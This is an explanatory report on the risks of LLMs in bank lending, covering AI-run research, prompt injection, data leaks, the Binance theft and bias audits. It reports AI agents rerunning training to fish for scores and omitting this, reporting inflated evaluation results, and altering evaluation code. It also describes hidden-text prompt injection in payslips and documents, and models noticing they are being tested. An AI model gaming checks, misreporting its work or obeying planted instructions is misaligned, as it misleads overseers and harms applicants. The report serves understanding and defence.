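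Newer models can do much better under controlled conditions. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models eight unpublished machine learning tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model. Each model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate coding agent did the programming. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) as the best attempt on each task from a group of 24 experts. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

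An auditing agent also checked the final submissions for cheating and flagged none from four leading models, including Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Across all models, the most common violation was training on the validation set, which accounted for a third of invalid submissions. In a further test, an older model, Opus 4.8, wrote its own code without a monitor checking its plans. Its scored submission broke the rules in one of 48 runs.

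This is good evidence that leading models don't routinely cheat when the work is well organised. However, the auditor was itself based on Opus 5.5, and people checked only the submissions it flagged, so they may have missed some violations. The main experiment was also carefully protected, because the model choosing the experiments never saw the test data or scores, and each task came with a reliable validation score. When the researchers withheld that score on four tasks, the efficiency of Opus 5.0 roughly halved, although with so few tasks the fall could be due to chance. A bank with a leaked column is in a worse position, because its score only appears to be reliable.

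Models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest human participants first measured how much the score varied between repeated runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different *seed*, the number that sets the random choices in training. An LLM that rarely repeats experiments could recommend replacing a bank's classifier because of a half-point gain that would disappear in a second run.

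### When the write-up misleads

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips. After an adjustment for its slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Fable 5's method achieved no improvement.

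Both models reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced better scores. Their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate the results, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model being trained). Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and for some of the measures, and Sol's left them out.

The write-ups also described the new mechanisms in detail, although these had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work they drew on. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups were not directly untrue. A sentence-by-sentence check might therefore miss the omissions. The newer GPT-6 Astra scored higher by partly rebuilding the human method, which was probably in its training data, without disclosing this.

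*What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) reports a similar gap in six preliminary runs of Fable 5. In one run, the trained model solved none of the 30 competition maths problems in the official test, while the agent reported 13.3% from its own evaluation. Some runs also involved contaminated data or changes to the official evaluation code.

Other agents reported failure honestly. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days for each, $3,000 to spend on the model and separate funds for computing. The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing rented machines that kept crashing. The original authors graded the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

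The researchers read the agents' code and logs and found no significant hiding or misreporting of results. The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and one found a statistical error that had briefly seemed to reverse its conclusion. The agents' main fault was drawing broad conclusions from small or hand-picked datasets. One agent tried a few ways of detecting a problem from a model's internal workings, failed, and concluded that no such method would help.

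An LLM could make the same mistake in a fairness report. If it compared 50 self-employed applicants with 50 employees and found 10 wrongful refusals in one group and five in the other, the difference would not be statistically significant. It would be true to report "We found no significant difference", but a busy committee could easily take that to mean the system treats both groups equally, which would not follow.

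The two studies may differ because Epoch AI's models were trying to beat a number, while the other agents had to satisfy reviewers. This is a guess, since each study had only a few runs, but it gives a bank reason to be careful about telling an LLM to keep working until accuracy reaches 90%.

A real gain in a test can also fail to carry over to live use. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes an Anthropic experiment in which nine Claude agents looked for ways to train a strong model using a weaker one as its teacher. On a scale where 1 means the strong model reaches its full ability, the agents scored 0.97, compared with 0.23 for two human researchers. When Anthropic tried the best method on one of its commercial models, the improvement was not statistically significant. The agents tended to exploit quirks of their particular models and data. A classifier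 tuned to one bank's old loans might do the same.

### What human reviewers catch

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. The usual remedy for errors is to have a person check the work. Some faults are easy to see, such as a script that crashes or a table with no results. But work that seems finished can also contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct, according to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

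A reviewer is much less likely to catch the leaked recovery fee, because the line that joins the two tables is valid and looks ordinary. To see the problem, the reviewer has to know when the collections team fills in that column. A loan officer with no programming experience might spot it in a list of columns faster than a software engineer reading the script.

Reviewers also need to see how the LLM got its result. Luo and colleagues had another LLM look for four kinds of fault in research projects, half of which contained the fault being checked for. This auditor was right 51% of the time when given only the finished paper, about the same as guessing, and 74% when it had the logs and code. The test didn't involve human reviewers, but a person reading only the paper would also have no record of discarded runs.

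Even with the logs and code, the auditor flagged 22% of the projects without leakage, while detecting 83% of those with it. If 50 of a bank's 1,000 scripts leaked data, an auditor with these error rates would flag about 42 of them and 209 of the others, so only about one in six flagged scripts would have a leak.

False alarms use up reviewers' time. In *AI in the Pipeline*, Rao (2025), a software engineer, describes adding an LLM to the process that checks and releases a company's code. The LLM told programmers to remove a package that the code plainly used, and reviewers felt obliged to act on every suggestion. Rao then had conventional checking programs confirm the LLM's claims and labeled unconfirmed ones as advisory. The LLM also helped by suggesting a test that exposed a crash on empty input. This is one engineer's experience, but it suggests that LLM reviewers work best on faults that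 a simple program can confirm. Such a program often can't confirm whether a column contains information from the future.

Agents may not fix the faults that reviewers find. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and didn't collect better data.

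### When there is too much code to read

In October 2026, OpenAI's researchers each ran 5.7 working days' worth of agent activity per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026). Few banks are likely to be near that level, but a smaller increase can still overwhelm their reviewers.

Suppose an LLM writes 100 scripts a week and five contain a silent error. A reviewer has time to read 20 scripts closely and catches 60% of the errors in them. On average, the reviewer finds 0.6 errors a week and 4.4 get through. If the LLM starts writing 500 scripts a week with the same error rate, the reviewer reads only 4% of them and still finds 0.6 errors, while 24.4 get through. A bank using this process could still truthfully tell its regulator that an experienced person reviews AI-written code.

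Developers increasingly have AI systems write the tests and check the code as well, according to Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026). This helps them handle the volume of code, but an LLM that mistakes the recovery fee for a fact about the applicant may write a test that only checks that the column is present and correctly formatted.

Tests with known right answers can sometimes replace reading every line of generated code. AI Central's *Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a compiler that Claude Opus 5.5 wrote, a program of 1.3 million lines that translates code into a form a computer can run. The developer in charge never read the code, but it passes all 181,711 test cases carried over from an existing compiler. Parts of the loan system can also be tested against known answers. For example, an applicant with an income of £3,000 and debt payments of £1,200 must get a debt-to-income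 ratio of 0.4, and joining two tables must not change the number of loans.

No such test can determine which columns belong in the model or what counts as a default. These decisions fit on a few pages, so the bank could have people who know its lending process read them closely and rely more on automatic tests for the rest. It could also separate roles as TasteVal does, keeping the final test loans away from the LLM that develops the classifier. The staff who hold those loans would have to rebuild each record as it stood on the application date, because using the LLM's table would bring the leak into their test as well.

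The bank can also run the new classifier alongside the old one for a few weeks without acting on the new scores. This would expose the problem with the recovery fee before it affected anyone, because the new classifier would approve almost every applicant. The miscounted missed payments might go unnoticed because the approval rate could look normal, and the bank could have to wait a year or more for enough loans to default before the error showed.

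## Do generative components expose systems to attacks and data leaks?

Some people who send documents to a bank want to change its decision, and an LLM that reads those documents gives them a new way to try. These attempts are deliberate, unlike a leaked column in a training table, which is an accident. The LLM also needs access to private records, and attackers may later probe the code it writes.

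### Instructions hidden in a payslip

When a bank uses an LLM to read payslips, its software sends the model a single text containing the bank's instructions ("record the monthly income") followed by the text of the applicant's document. The LLM predicts what should come next, and nothing in that mechanism separates the instructions from the document. If the document includes a sentence saying to record a higher income, the LLM may do so. Security researchers call it *prompt injection* when a model wrongly follows text in its input as an instruction.

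People checking a document may not see all the text that an LLM receives from it. For *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) generated 9,774 PDF files that look normal on screen but contain hidden text, for example in white type or beyond the edge of the page. Software that extracts the words for an LLM collects the hidden ones too. It often discards their colour and position, which were the best evidence that something was wrong.

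Suppose an applicant earns £3,000 a month, pays £1,200 towards debts and has missed one payment. The bank's classifier gives a default probability of 15.4%, just above the 15% cut-off. If hidden text causes the LLM to record an income of £4,000, the probability falls to 13.0% and the bank grants the loan, even though the classifier has worked correctly.

The applicant could also be the victim. An employer's reference or a letter from a former business partner could contain hidden text that makes the LLM describe the applicant as unreliable, and the applicant would have no reason to suspect it.

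Databases once had a similar weakness, called SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form could run as a command. Programmers fixed it by sending commands and data separately. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that LLMs may never get an equally complete fix because they don't distinguish between commands and data internally. The article adds that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for an LLM.

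People already hide prompts for LLMs in documents when they have something to gain. *PhantomLint* (2025) reports finding many real CVs with hidden prompts, almost all of which told an LLM to recommend the candidate. The organisers of ICML 2025, a leading machine learning conference, found hidden prompts in papers they had already accepted. These cases do not show how often the prompts worked.

### How often the attacks work

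*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026) reports the closest test to payslip reading. Five LLMs turned industrial documents into structured records, such as a supplier's safety sheet into a hazard summary. Instructions hidden in the documents succeeded in 57% of trials. That average is a poor guide to the best current models, because three of the five were small open models that followed nearly all the hidden instructions and a fourth was the older GPT-4o.

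The fifth, a Claude Sonnet model, was much more resistant. Attacks on it succeeded 10.7% of the time overall. It never followed an instruction to abandon its task, and it left out information in only 5% of trials. But when the planted text told it to replace a true fact with a false one, as a dishonest loan applicant would want, it did so 45% of the time. Watson and colleagues suggest that such text looks like an ordinary correction.

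*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports lower attack success rates from a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models from 2025. To succeed, an attack had to make an agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer. The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

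Contestants could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for, so Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as an upper bound for a single attempt. But an attacker can try more than once, and if each attempt independently has a 0.5% chance of success, 100 attempts have a 39% chance of at least one success. A bank can limit repeat applications, but an attacker could practise elsewhere. Some attack strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models, so wording that works against one bank's LLM may also work against another's.

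A model can resist an attack and still fail to finish its task. *INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models and found that attacks compromised Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 8.4% of runs, but the share of tasks it completed fell from 75% to about 53%. For example, an applicant whose payslip contained stray hidden text from a template might get no answer.

### How private records get out

*Agentic AI and Security* (2025) uses the programmer Simon Willison's rule of thumb that an LLM system risks leaking data when it can read sensitive material, takes in text from outsiders and can send information out. In one attack the article describes, a company's support tickets flowed automatically into its internal issue tracker. A malicious ticket could cause an employee's LLM assistant to look for access keys and copy them into a public comment.

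Many banks would want an assistant with similar abilities. A *retrieval tool* searches an organisation's files and adds what it finds to the LLM's input. If a loan officer's assistant can search every customer's file, a hidden instruction in one applicant's letter might cause the assistant to include another customer's debts in its summary. The bank can prevent this by limiting the search to files about the applicant, whatever query the LLM generates.

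Hosted models add another place where records can leak, because the bank sends its payslips to a supplier. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) cites a fault in an open-source component of ChatGPT that exposed some users' names, email addresses and payment details. The fault was in ordinary software and could have happened at any online service, but a bank that uses an LLM supplier is exposed to that supplier's faults as well as its own.

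Logs help detect attacks, but they can also expose personal data. The National Cyber Security Centre article suggests storing enough to spot an attack, possibly including all of the LLM's inputs and outputs. The bank also needs these records to investigate complaints. If it handles 1,000 applications a week in five LLM steps, a year of full logs contains 260,000 entries, many with copies of payslips and bank statements. Engineers who aren't allowed to open the customer database might be able to read the logs. Deleting names early makes the logs safer but can make it harder to reconstruct the case of an applicant who was wrongly refused.

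Private records can also reappear in synthetic data. Moia and colleagues point to studies showing that LLMs memorise some of their training data, so an LLM that a bank has fine-tuned on case notes may repeat parts of them. An LLM can also copy from examples in its prompt. Suppose the bank supplies ten real records of fishing crews and asks for 400 invented ones. One of the 400 describes a 58-year-old skipper from a small harbour with the same income and missed payments as a real customer. The row has no name, but neighbours could recognise the customer from it. If the bank believes that none of the borrowers are real, it may give the table to an outside developer.

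The bank can compare each invented row with the nearest real one and delete close matches. Rare borrowers are the easiest to identify, so this check will probably delete more of their rows than anyone else's, which would worsen the loss of rare cases described earlier.

### Insecure code and invented packages

Code can do everything its owner asked for and still be unsafe. Suppose an LLM writes the web page where applicants view their documents. The code checks that the visitor has logged in, but not that the documents belong to that visitor. Every test in which applicants open their own documents will pass, even though they could also open other applicants' documents.

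In 2024 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gave five LLMs the same set of programming prompts. Almost half of the resulting code samples contained bugs, many serious enough that an attacker might exploit them. The researchers chose prompts likely to produce insecure code, so the result doesn't estimate how often bugs occur in everyday programming, and the models are now old. The researchers' explanation may still apply. They found that developers mostly compared coding models on whether their programs worked, which gave developers little reason to make the programs secure.

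The invented package names described earlier are also a security flaw. Spracklen and colleagues (2025) had models write 576,000 code samples. When they repeated prompts that had produced an invented name, 43% of the names reappeared in all ten repetitions. This predictability makes the attack practical, because an attacker can prompt the same model to find out which names to register for malicious packages.

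The risk to any one bank is small. If its LLM suggests 200 packages in a year and 4% are invented, the bank gets eight false names, most of which will cause an error when someone tries to install them. If 1% of the invented names have become real packages, as in Churilov's tests, the bank might encounter one about every 12 years, and it might be harmless. But a malicious package could run on a machine that holds customer records. A list of approved packages, enforced by the installation software, removes most of this risk at little expense.

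### The Binance theft

In October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, with the help of one of the company's AI tools. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) summarises the company's account. In June an engineer downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a common program for installing software. Binance replaced the engineer's computer, but the hackers had already learned who worked on the company's wallets. In September they posed as recruiters and persuaded another employee to download a coding exercise containing malware.

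On 20 October the attackers used that employee's computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two more engineers' machines. On one of those machines they found a permission to deploy software on Binance's systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run the program that started the theft.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the new element in the hack was the victim's AI, not the attacker's. The other steps were a poisoned installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission, and Segal says none of them required a model.

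The published steps of the Binance theft count against blaming all of it on AI. The engineer was only trying to install an AI coding tool in June, and the malware came with Homebrew. Landymore (2026), however, in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, blames "vibe coding", which means having an AI write software from loose descriptions.

The AI tool's role in the attack is still unclear. Binance's first report did not explain which of the tool's functions the hackers abused, according to Mynavi News' *Binance、約1兆円規模の暗号資産被害の手口を公表* (2026). They may have used prompt injection or just used the tool as the engineer could. The second possibility would be just as relevant to a bank, because an assistant with wide access is useful to anyone who takes over an employee's account. Binance has since rebuilt its internal AI tools and their access controls, according to The National's *Binance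 says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026).

### Separating reading from acting

Many defences try to make the LLM recognise an attack. One, called spotlighting, marks the untrusted part of the input to stop the model from following instructions in it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) cites a study in which attackers got past 12 recent defences, including spotlighting, by adapting their attacks to each one.

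Scanning for hidden text can also raise many false alarms when tampering is rare. Thienpreecha and Subramanian's best detector classified 95.9% of files correctly in a test where half had been tampered with. Suppose 100 of a bank's 100,000 payslips contain hidden instructions, and the detector is wrong about 4% of both kinds. It would catch 96 of the 100 but also flag about 4,000 honest applicants. It might raise fewer false alarms on ordinary payslips, because the harmless test files had been altered to resemble the tampered ones. But the researchers don't claim that it would work on unfamiliar kinds of attack.

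A stronger approach assumes that the LLM will sometimes obey the wrong text and limits what can happen when it does. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes Willison's design with two LLMs, which a system called CaMeL develops further. In the loan system, it could work like this:

1. A planning LLM receives only the bank's request and writes a short program: read the payslip, store the income in this applicant's record, and send the file to a clerk if the income is unreadable. It never sees the payslip.
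2. A second LLM reads the payslip. It has no tools and can return only a number or "unreadable".
3. Ordinary software runs the program and labels each value with its source, in this case "from the applicant".
4. Before every action, fixed rules check the labels. A value from the applicant may go into the income column, but it may not choose an email address or approve a loan.

A hidden instruction to approve the loan no longer has any effect, because the LLM that reads it can't approve anything. This protection works even if neither model detects the attack.

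Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), who built CaMeL, tested it on AgentDojo, a set of tasks for AI assistants that includes handling email and making bank payments. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks while guaranteeing that untrusted text could not change the planned steps or send data where the rules forbade it, compared with 84% for the same kind of assistant without protection. CaMeL works less well when the next step depends on what a document says, such as when a user asks the assistant to do whatever an email requests. Reading payslips follows the same steps every time, so a bank using CaMeL for that would probably see a smaller drop in completed tasks.

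The design doesn't stop the second LLM from returning £4,000 for a £3,000 payslip. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) notes more generally that a document can sway a model's judgement even if the model never treats it as a command. The bank can catch a false income with the rule described earlier, which compares it with the salary payments on the applicant's bank statements, but no such rule can check whether an LLM's summary of a letter is too favourable. If an LLM reads that letter and recommends a verdict, separation protects the bank's other files and systems much better than it protects the recommendation.

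### Is a classifier safer?

Attackers can fool classifiers too. Changes to a photograph that are too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier choose the wrong category. Loan applicants can also move debts around before they apply, or forge a payslip, which would deceive a clerk as easily as it would an LLM.

A bank can work out what an attacker would have to change to fool a simple loan classifier. For example, an applicant who earns £3,000 and has missed two payments gets under the 15% cut-off only if monthly debt payments fall from £1,200 to below about £400, so staff know to ask for proof of those payments. Nobody can list every instruction that might manipulate an LLM, because there are endless ways to word one. An attacker can also write one without knowing the model's weights.

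A fooled LLM can also do more damage than a fooled loan classifier. The classifier returns a wrong number for one applicant, but it can't search other customers' files or send an email. An LLM can do both if the bank gives it access, and most of the extra danger comes from that access. An LLM that can only return an applicant's income is nearly as limited as the classifier, though it can still return a false income, which the classifier will use as if it were true.

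## What happens to the people these systems decide about

A false income or a bad label affects an applicant only through the decision that follows, and such mistakes may fall on some groups more than others. The usual test for this comes from experiments on human employers. Researchers write pairs of applications that are identical except for one detail, such as a name more common among Black or white Americans, and compare the decisions. If each answer is yes or no,

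gap = (pairs where only the first applicant succeeds − pairs where only the second does) / all pairs

Nothing else differs within a pair, so a consistent gap must come from the detail that changed.

### Mortgage applicants who differ only by race

In April 2024, Bowen, Stein and colleagues ran what they call the first audit of this kind in finance, published in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (2025). They took 1,000 real American mortgage applications and made six versions of each, labelling the applicant Black or white and assigning a credit score of 640, 715 or 790. They then asked GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate.

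GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for white applicants and gave them interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. In the main analysis, being labelled Black lowered the chance of approval about as much as losing 120 points of credit score, though the paper's introduction puts the figure at 52. The racial gaps were larger for weaker applicants. With a credit score of 654 and an average loan of $334,000, a Black borrower would pay about $35,700 more in interest over 30 years than an identical white borrower.

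The explicit label is unrealistic, because American lenders may not use race in their decisions. But gaps also appeared when the researchers instead signalled race through names, or through cities with larger or smaller Black populations. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta showed similar patterns.

The researchers also tried simply telling the model to "use no bias". This eliminated the gap in approvals and cut the gap in interest rates from 0.35 points to 0.14.

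Human lenders seem to do better than GPT-4 Turbo did without that instruction. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, finds that observable risk factors explain most of the difference in refusal rates between white and minority applicants. Risk factors missing from the data explain at least some of the remaining gap of 1 to 2 percentage points. The comparison with GPT-4 Turbo is loose because real applicants differ in many ways, while the experiment changed only one. *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* links automated underwriting, an older form of automation, to smaller racial gaps in who gets a loan but slightly larger gaps in what the loan costs.

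Bowen and colleagues made a closer comparison using approved loans with known outcomes. After they adjusted for risk, real lenders charged Black and white borrowers about the same, and the two groups fell behind on payments at similar rates. The LLM also recommended charging both groups about the same when its input left out race, but it recommended charging Black borrowers more when race was included. Including race therefore made the recommendations less fair, with no sign that it made them more accurate.

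A bank can use a script to delete names before an LLM reads a document, but an address or an employer may still suggest the applicant's background. Bowen and colleagues don't expect lenders to leave underwriting to an off-the-shelf LLM. In the loan system, a similar bias would more likely appear in a lukewarm summary of an applicant's letter, which is harder to measure than an approval or a denial.

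### Newer models in hiring and lending

The direction of racial bias appears to have changed since the first popular LLMs. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models real job adverts and 24,024 pairs of candidates who differed only in name. Each model answered "yes" or "no" to whether a candidate should get a phone interview. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443, so

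gap = (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.1 percentage points

The table compares some of the models with human recruiters at the 108 American firms in the earlier experiment with invented applications.

| Who decided | Advantage for white-sounding names, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (May 2023) | 2.1 |
| GPT-4o mini (July 2024) | −0.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters (July 2024) | −3.0 |
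| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters (November 2024) | −0.2 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4 mini (March 2026) | −0.1 (not significant) |

Of the 13 models released in 2024 or later, none significantly favoured white-sounding names and nine significantly favoured Black-sounding ones. Most of the 13 also favoured women, in one case by 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers' post-training caused the reversal, but they didn't test this explanation or any fix, and their sample includes only one model from 2023.

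An employer can't conclude from the table that recent models are fair to everyone. The study didn't vary age, and Bone and colleagues found that post-training made models less favourable to older candidates. Evidence from outside the United States is thinner. According to *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), one study in India found that LLMs shortlisted dominant-caste names more often, and another found no significant effect when it changed names in interview transcripts to suggest a different gender, caste or region.

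*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on job applications, credit files and emergency patients. The models rated the cases, gave yes-or-no decisions and ranked people. With 36 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about two false alarms, so the researchers applied a stricter standard, which none of the 36 differences met. In the yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap between Black and white names was 0.2 points, plus or minus about 0.4.

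The order of the list mattered as much as any group difference. Candidates listed first ranked an average of 0.11 places higher out of four. This effect is arbitrary rather than prejudiced, but it could become a group difference if an employer's list puts one group nearer the top, as an alphabetical list might. Shuffling the list for each request removes that risk.

Models may also behave better when they can tell that they are being tested. When the candidates in a ranking were identical apart from their names, the models described the request as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. When the researchers hid the comparison among candidates of varying quality, the models mentioned a test only 2% of the time. These disguised rankings showed no detectable racial gap either, so the good results probably don't depend on the models recognizing a test. In hiring, the researchers could rule out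 a penalty of more than about 0.05 places for Black names, but they could have missed penalties of 0.13 places in lending and 0.23 in triage.

### Patients with the same symptoms

Medical audits have found larger differences, though mostly for traits other than race. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) summarises the largest audit, which Omar and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine*. They gave nine LLMs 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million answers. The models recommended advanced scans such as MRI more often for high-income patients, and more often recommended no further tests for low-income patients. Black, homeless and LGBTQIA+ patients were more likely to get recommendations for urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments, according to UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*.

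An earlier version of the study, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), used 500 cases. It found that labelling a patient Black, homeless or transgender raised the chance of an "urgent" rating by less than 2 percentage points on average. The effects on recommendations for mental health assessments were much larger. GPT-4o was 73% more likely to recommend one for a homeless patient than for the same patient with no background given.

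Some of these differences could be reasonable, since a doctor might keep a homeless patient in hospital longer because they have nowhere to recover. It is much harder to justify sending a patient with a broken wrist for a psychiatric assessment because they are bisexual. The differences in the published study also didn't match what doctors would recommend.

Prompting worked less well as a fix than it did in lending. UCSF reports that it reduced bias in 67% of GPT-4o's cases. *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with GPT-5 and found no improvement. GPT-5 recommended mental health screening in every case for several LGBTQIA+ groups, while GPT-4o recommended it in 41% to 73% of cases for similar groups.

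The latest results on racial and sex bias in pain treatment are much better. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested 17 models in 24 configurations on 56 cases, varying the patient's race and sex. None of the 1,386 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons, and the models' pain ratings differed between groups by less than one point on a 0-to-10 scale.

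Human clinicians have a worse record of bias in treating pain than LLMs do. In research that Young and Matthews review, half of a sample of white medical students and junior doctors believed myths about how Black and white bodies differ. Those who did also gave lower pain ratings to a Black patient. In one emergency department study, 45% of women received an opioid, compared with 56% of men with similar pain. The evidence on LLMs is weaker for opioids than for pain ratings. The first of Young and Matthews's two studies couldn't rule out opioid gaps of about 20 points, larger than the 11-point gap in the emergency department study.

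The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's race or sex. The same white male patient received the high opioid dose in 6% of responses from one configuration and 93% from another. Differences in software and prompt format may account for some of that range. Even so, a hospital that tested one model for racial bias and found none could still be giving all its patients poor advice.

The medical findings conflict less than they seem to. Omar and colleagues found their largest effects for homelessness and sexual orientation, which the pain study didn't test. Young and Matthews also cite an audit in which a history of mental illness, homelessness or drug use led to harmful changes in priority, while race, language and insurance did not. Finding no bias by race and none by sex also doesn't rule out bias affecting one combination of the two. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive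 Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) examined this question in emergency triage.

### What a paired audit can miss

LLMs sometimes give different answers to the same input, so an auditor needs to know how often this happens before attributing a changed answer to an applicant's name. Suppose a bank runs 1,000 unchanged applications twice, and 90 recommendations change. It then changes only the names, and 100 recommendations change. The names can account for only about 10 of those changes. Young and Matthews cite a study of six clinical models in which between 2.5% and 23.7% of repeated answers differed, so many reported effects of changing a patient's group could be mostly noise.

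An average can also hide real effects. Suppose the word "Black" raises the interest rate by one point for 50 applicants and lowers it by one point for another 50. The average difference is zero, but 100 people get a different rate because of their race. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) therefore reports how often the rate changed as well as the average difference.

A model may pass an audit and still carry a racial signal that could affect its decisions later. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) studied this in a preliminary draft, *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*. They tested Google's Gemma 3, an open model with 12 billion parameters, on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name, and found no racial gap in its decisions.

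They then looked inside the model. An LLM passes text through a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers, *h*. The researchers averaged the difference between the lists for Black-named and white-named applicants to get a "race direction", μ. They added a multiple of it while the model was processing an application:

new h = h + α × μ

At some layers, this reversed nearly all the decisions. Moving approved white applicants towards the Black average changed many approvals to refusals, but moving Black applicants towards the white average had little effect. A Qwen model showed the opposite pattern.

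This is weaker evidence of danger than it sounds. α ranged from 5 to 40, so the researchers were adding at least five times the average difference between the two groups, and no real name would have such an effect. Two of their other results matter more to a bank. Another LLM, told to keep rewording the prompt, found versions that made the model biased against Black applicants without openly asking for bias. Fine-tuning fewer than 6,000 numbers in one layer also made the model consistently biased. Bowen and colleagues found that one sentence can remove a gap, so a different sentence might also create one. The bank should repeat its audit whenever it changes the prompt or fine-tunes the model.

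### When the stated reasons are not the real ones

A loan applicant who suspects bias will want to know why the bank refused them. Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it gives the factors that produced the decision. An LLM writes an explanation by continuing the text before it, which may include its own decision. The explanation can therefore be persuasive but have little to do with how the model reached that decision.

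Bowen and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo's loan recommendations varied with applicants' personal characteristics, even though its output stated that it relied on objective criteria and ignored those characteristics when they asked whether it would discriminate.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) tested whether models' explanations reveal what influenced their answers. They showed GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model several example questions in which the right answer was always option A, followed by a new question. The models chose A more often even when it was wrong, and their explanations justified A using the content of the question. In a second test, the prompt suggested a wrong answer, and GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by about 36 percentage points. The researchers checked 426 explanations for biased answers, and only one mentioned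 what had swayed the model.

Later models that write out their reasoning before answering are more open, but not reliably. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic slipped hints about the answer into questions. When the models used a hint, their written reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time on average for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. These were quiz questions and the models are no longer current, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's loan recommendations. But a bank can't tell from reading a model's explanation whether it reflects how the model reached its answer.

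The bank's classifier doesn't have this problem. For the applicant who spends 40% of income on debt payments and has missed two payments, the formula adds 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 for the debts and 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 for the missed payments. Software can work out which factor counted most, and an LLM can put that into a polite letter. A simple program can then check that the letter gives no other reasons.

Even a faithful explanation of the classifier can hide an LLM's mistake. When the LLM records an income of £1,500 for the applicant who earns £3,000 and has never missed a payment, the debts add 1.6 to the total instead of 0.8. The letter accurately gives the classifier's reason, which is that debt payments are too high for the applicant's income. The applicant has no way to know that the bank used the wrong income unless the letter also states that figure.

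### What the law requires

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender must respond within 30 days of receiving a completed credit application. If it refuses, it must give the main reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. The reasons must be specific, so the lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The rule contains no exception for models that are hard to explain. A bank that follows an LLM's recommendation to refuse may be unable to comply, because it can't be sure what the main reasons were.

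However, the regulation doesn't require the lender to explain how a factor counted against the applicant. A letter that gives "income" as the reason could satisfy the law without revealing that the bank had halved the figure. The same Act prohibits discrimination based on race, sex or age, among other grounds, so a lender that followed GPT-4 Turbo's recommendations in the mortgage experiment would have broken it.

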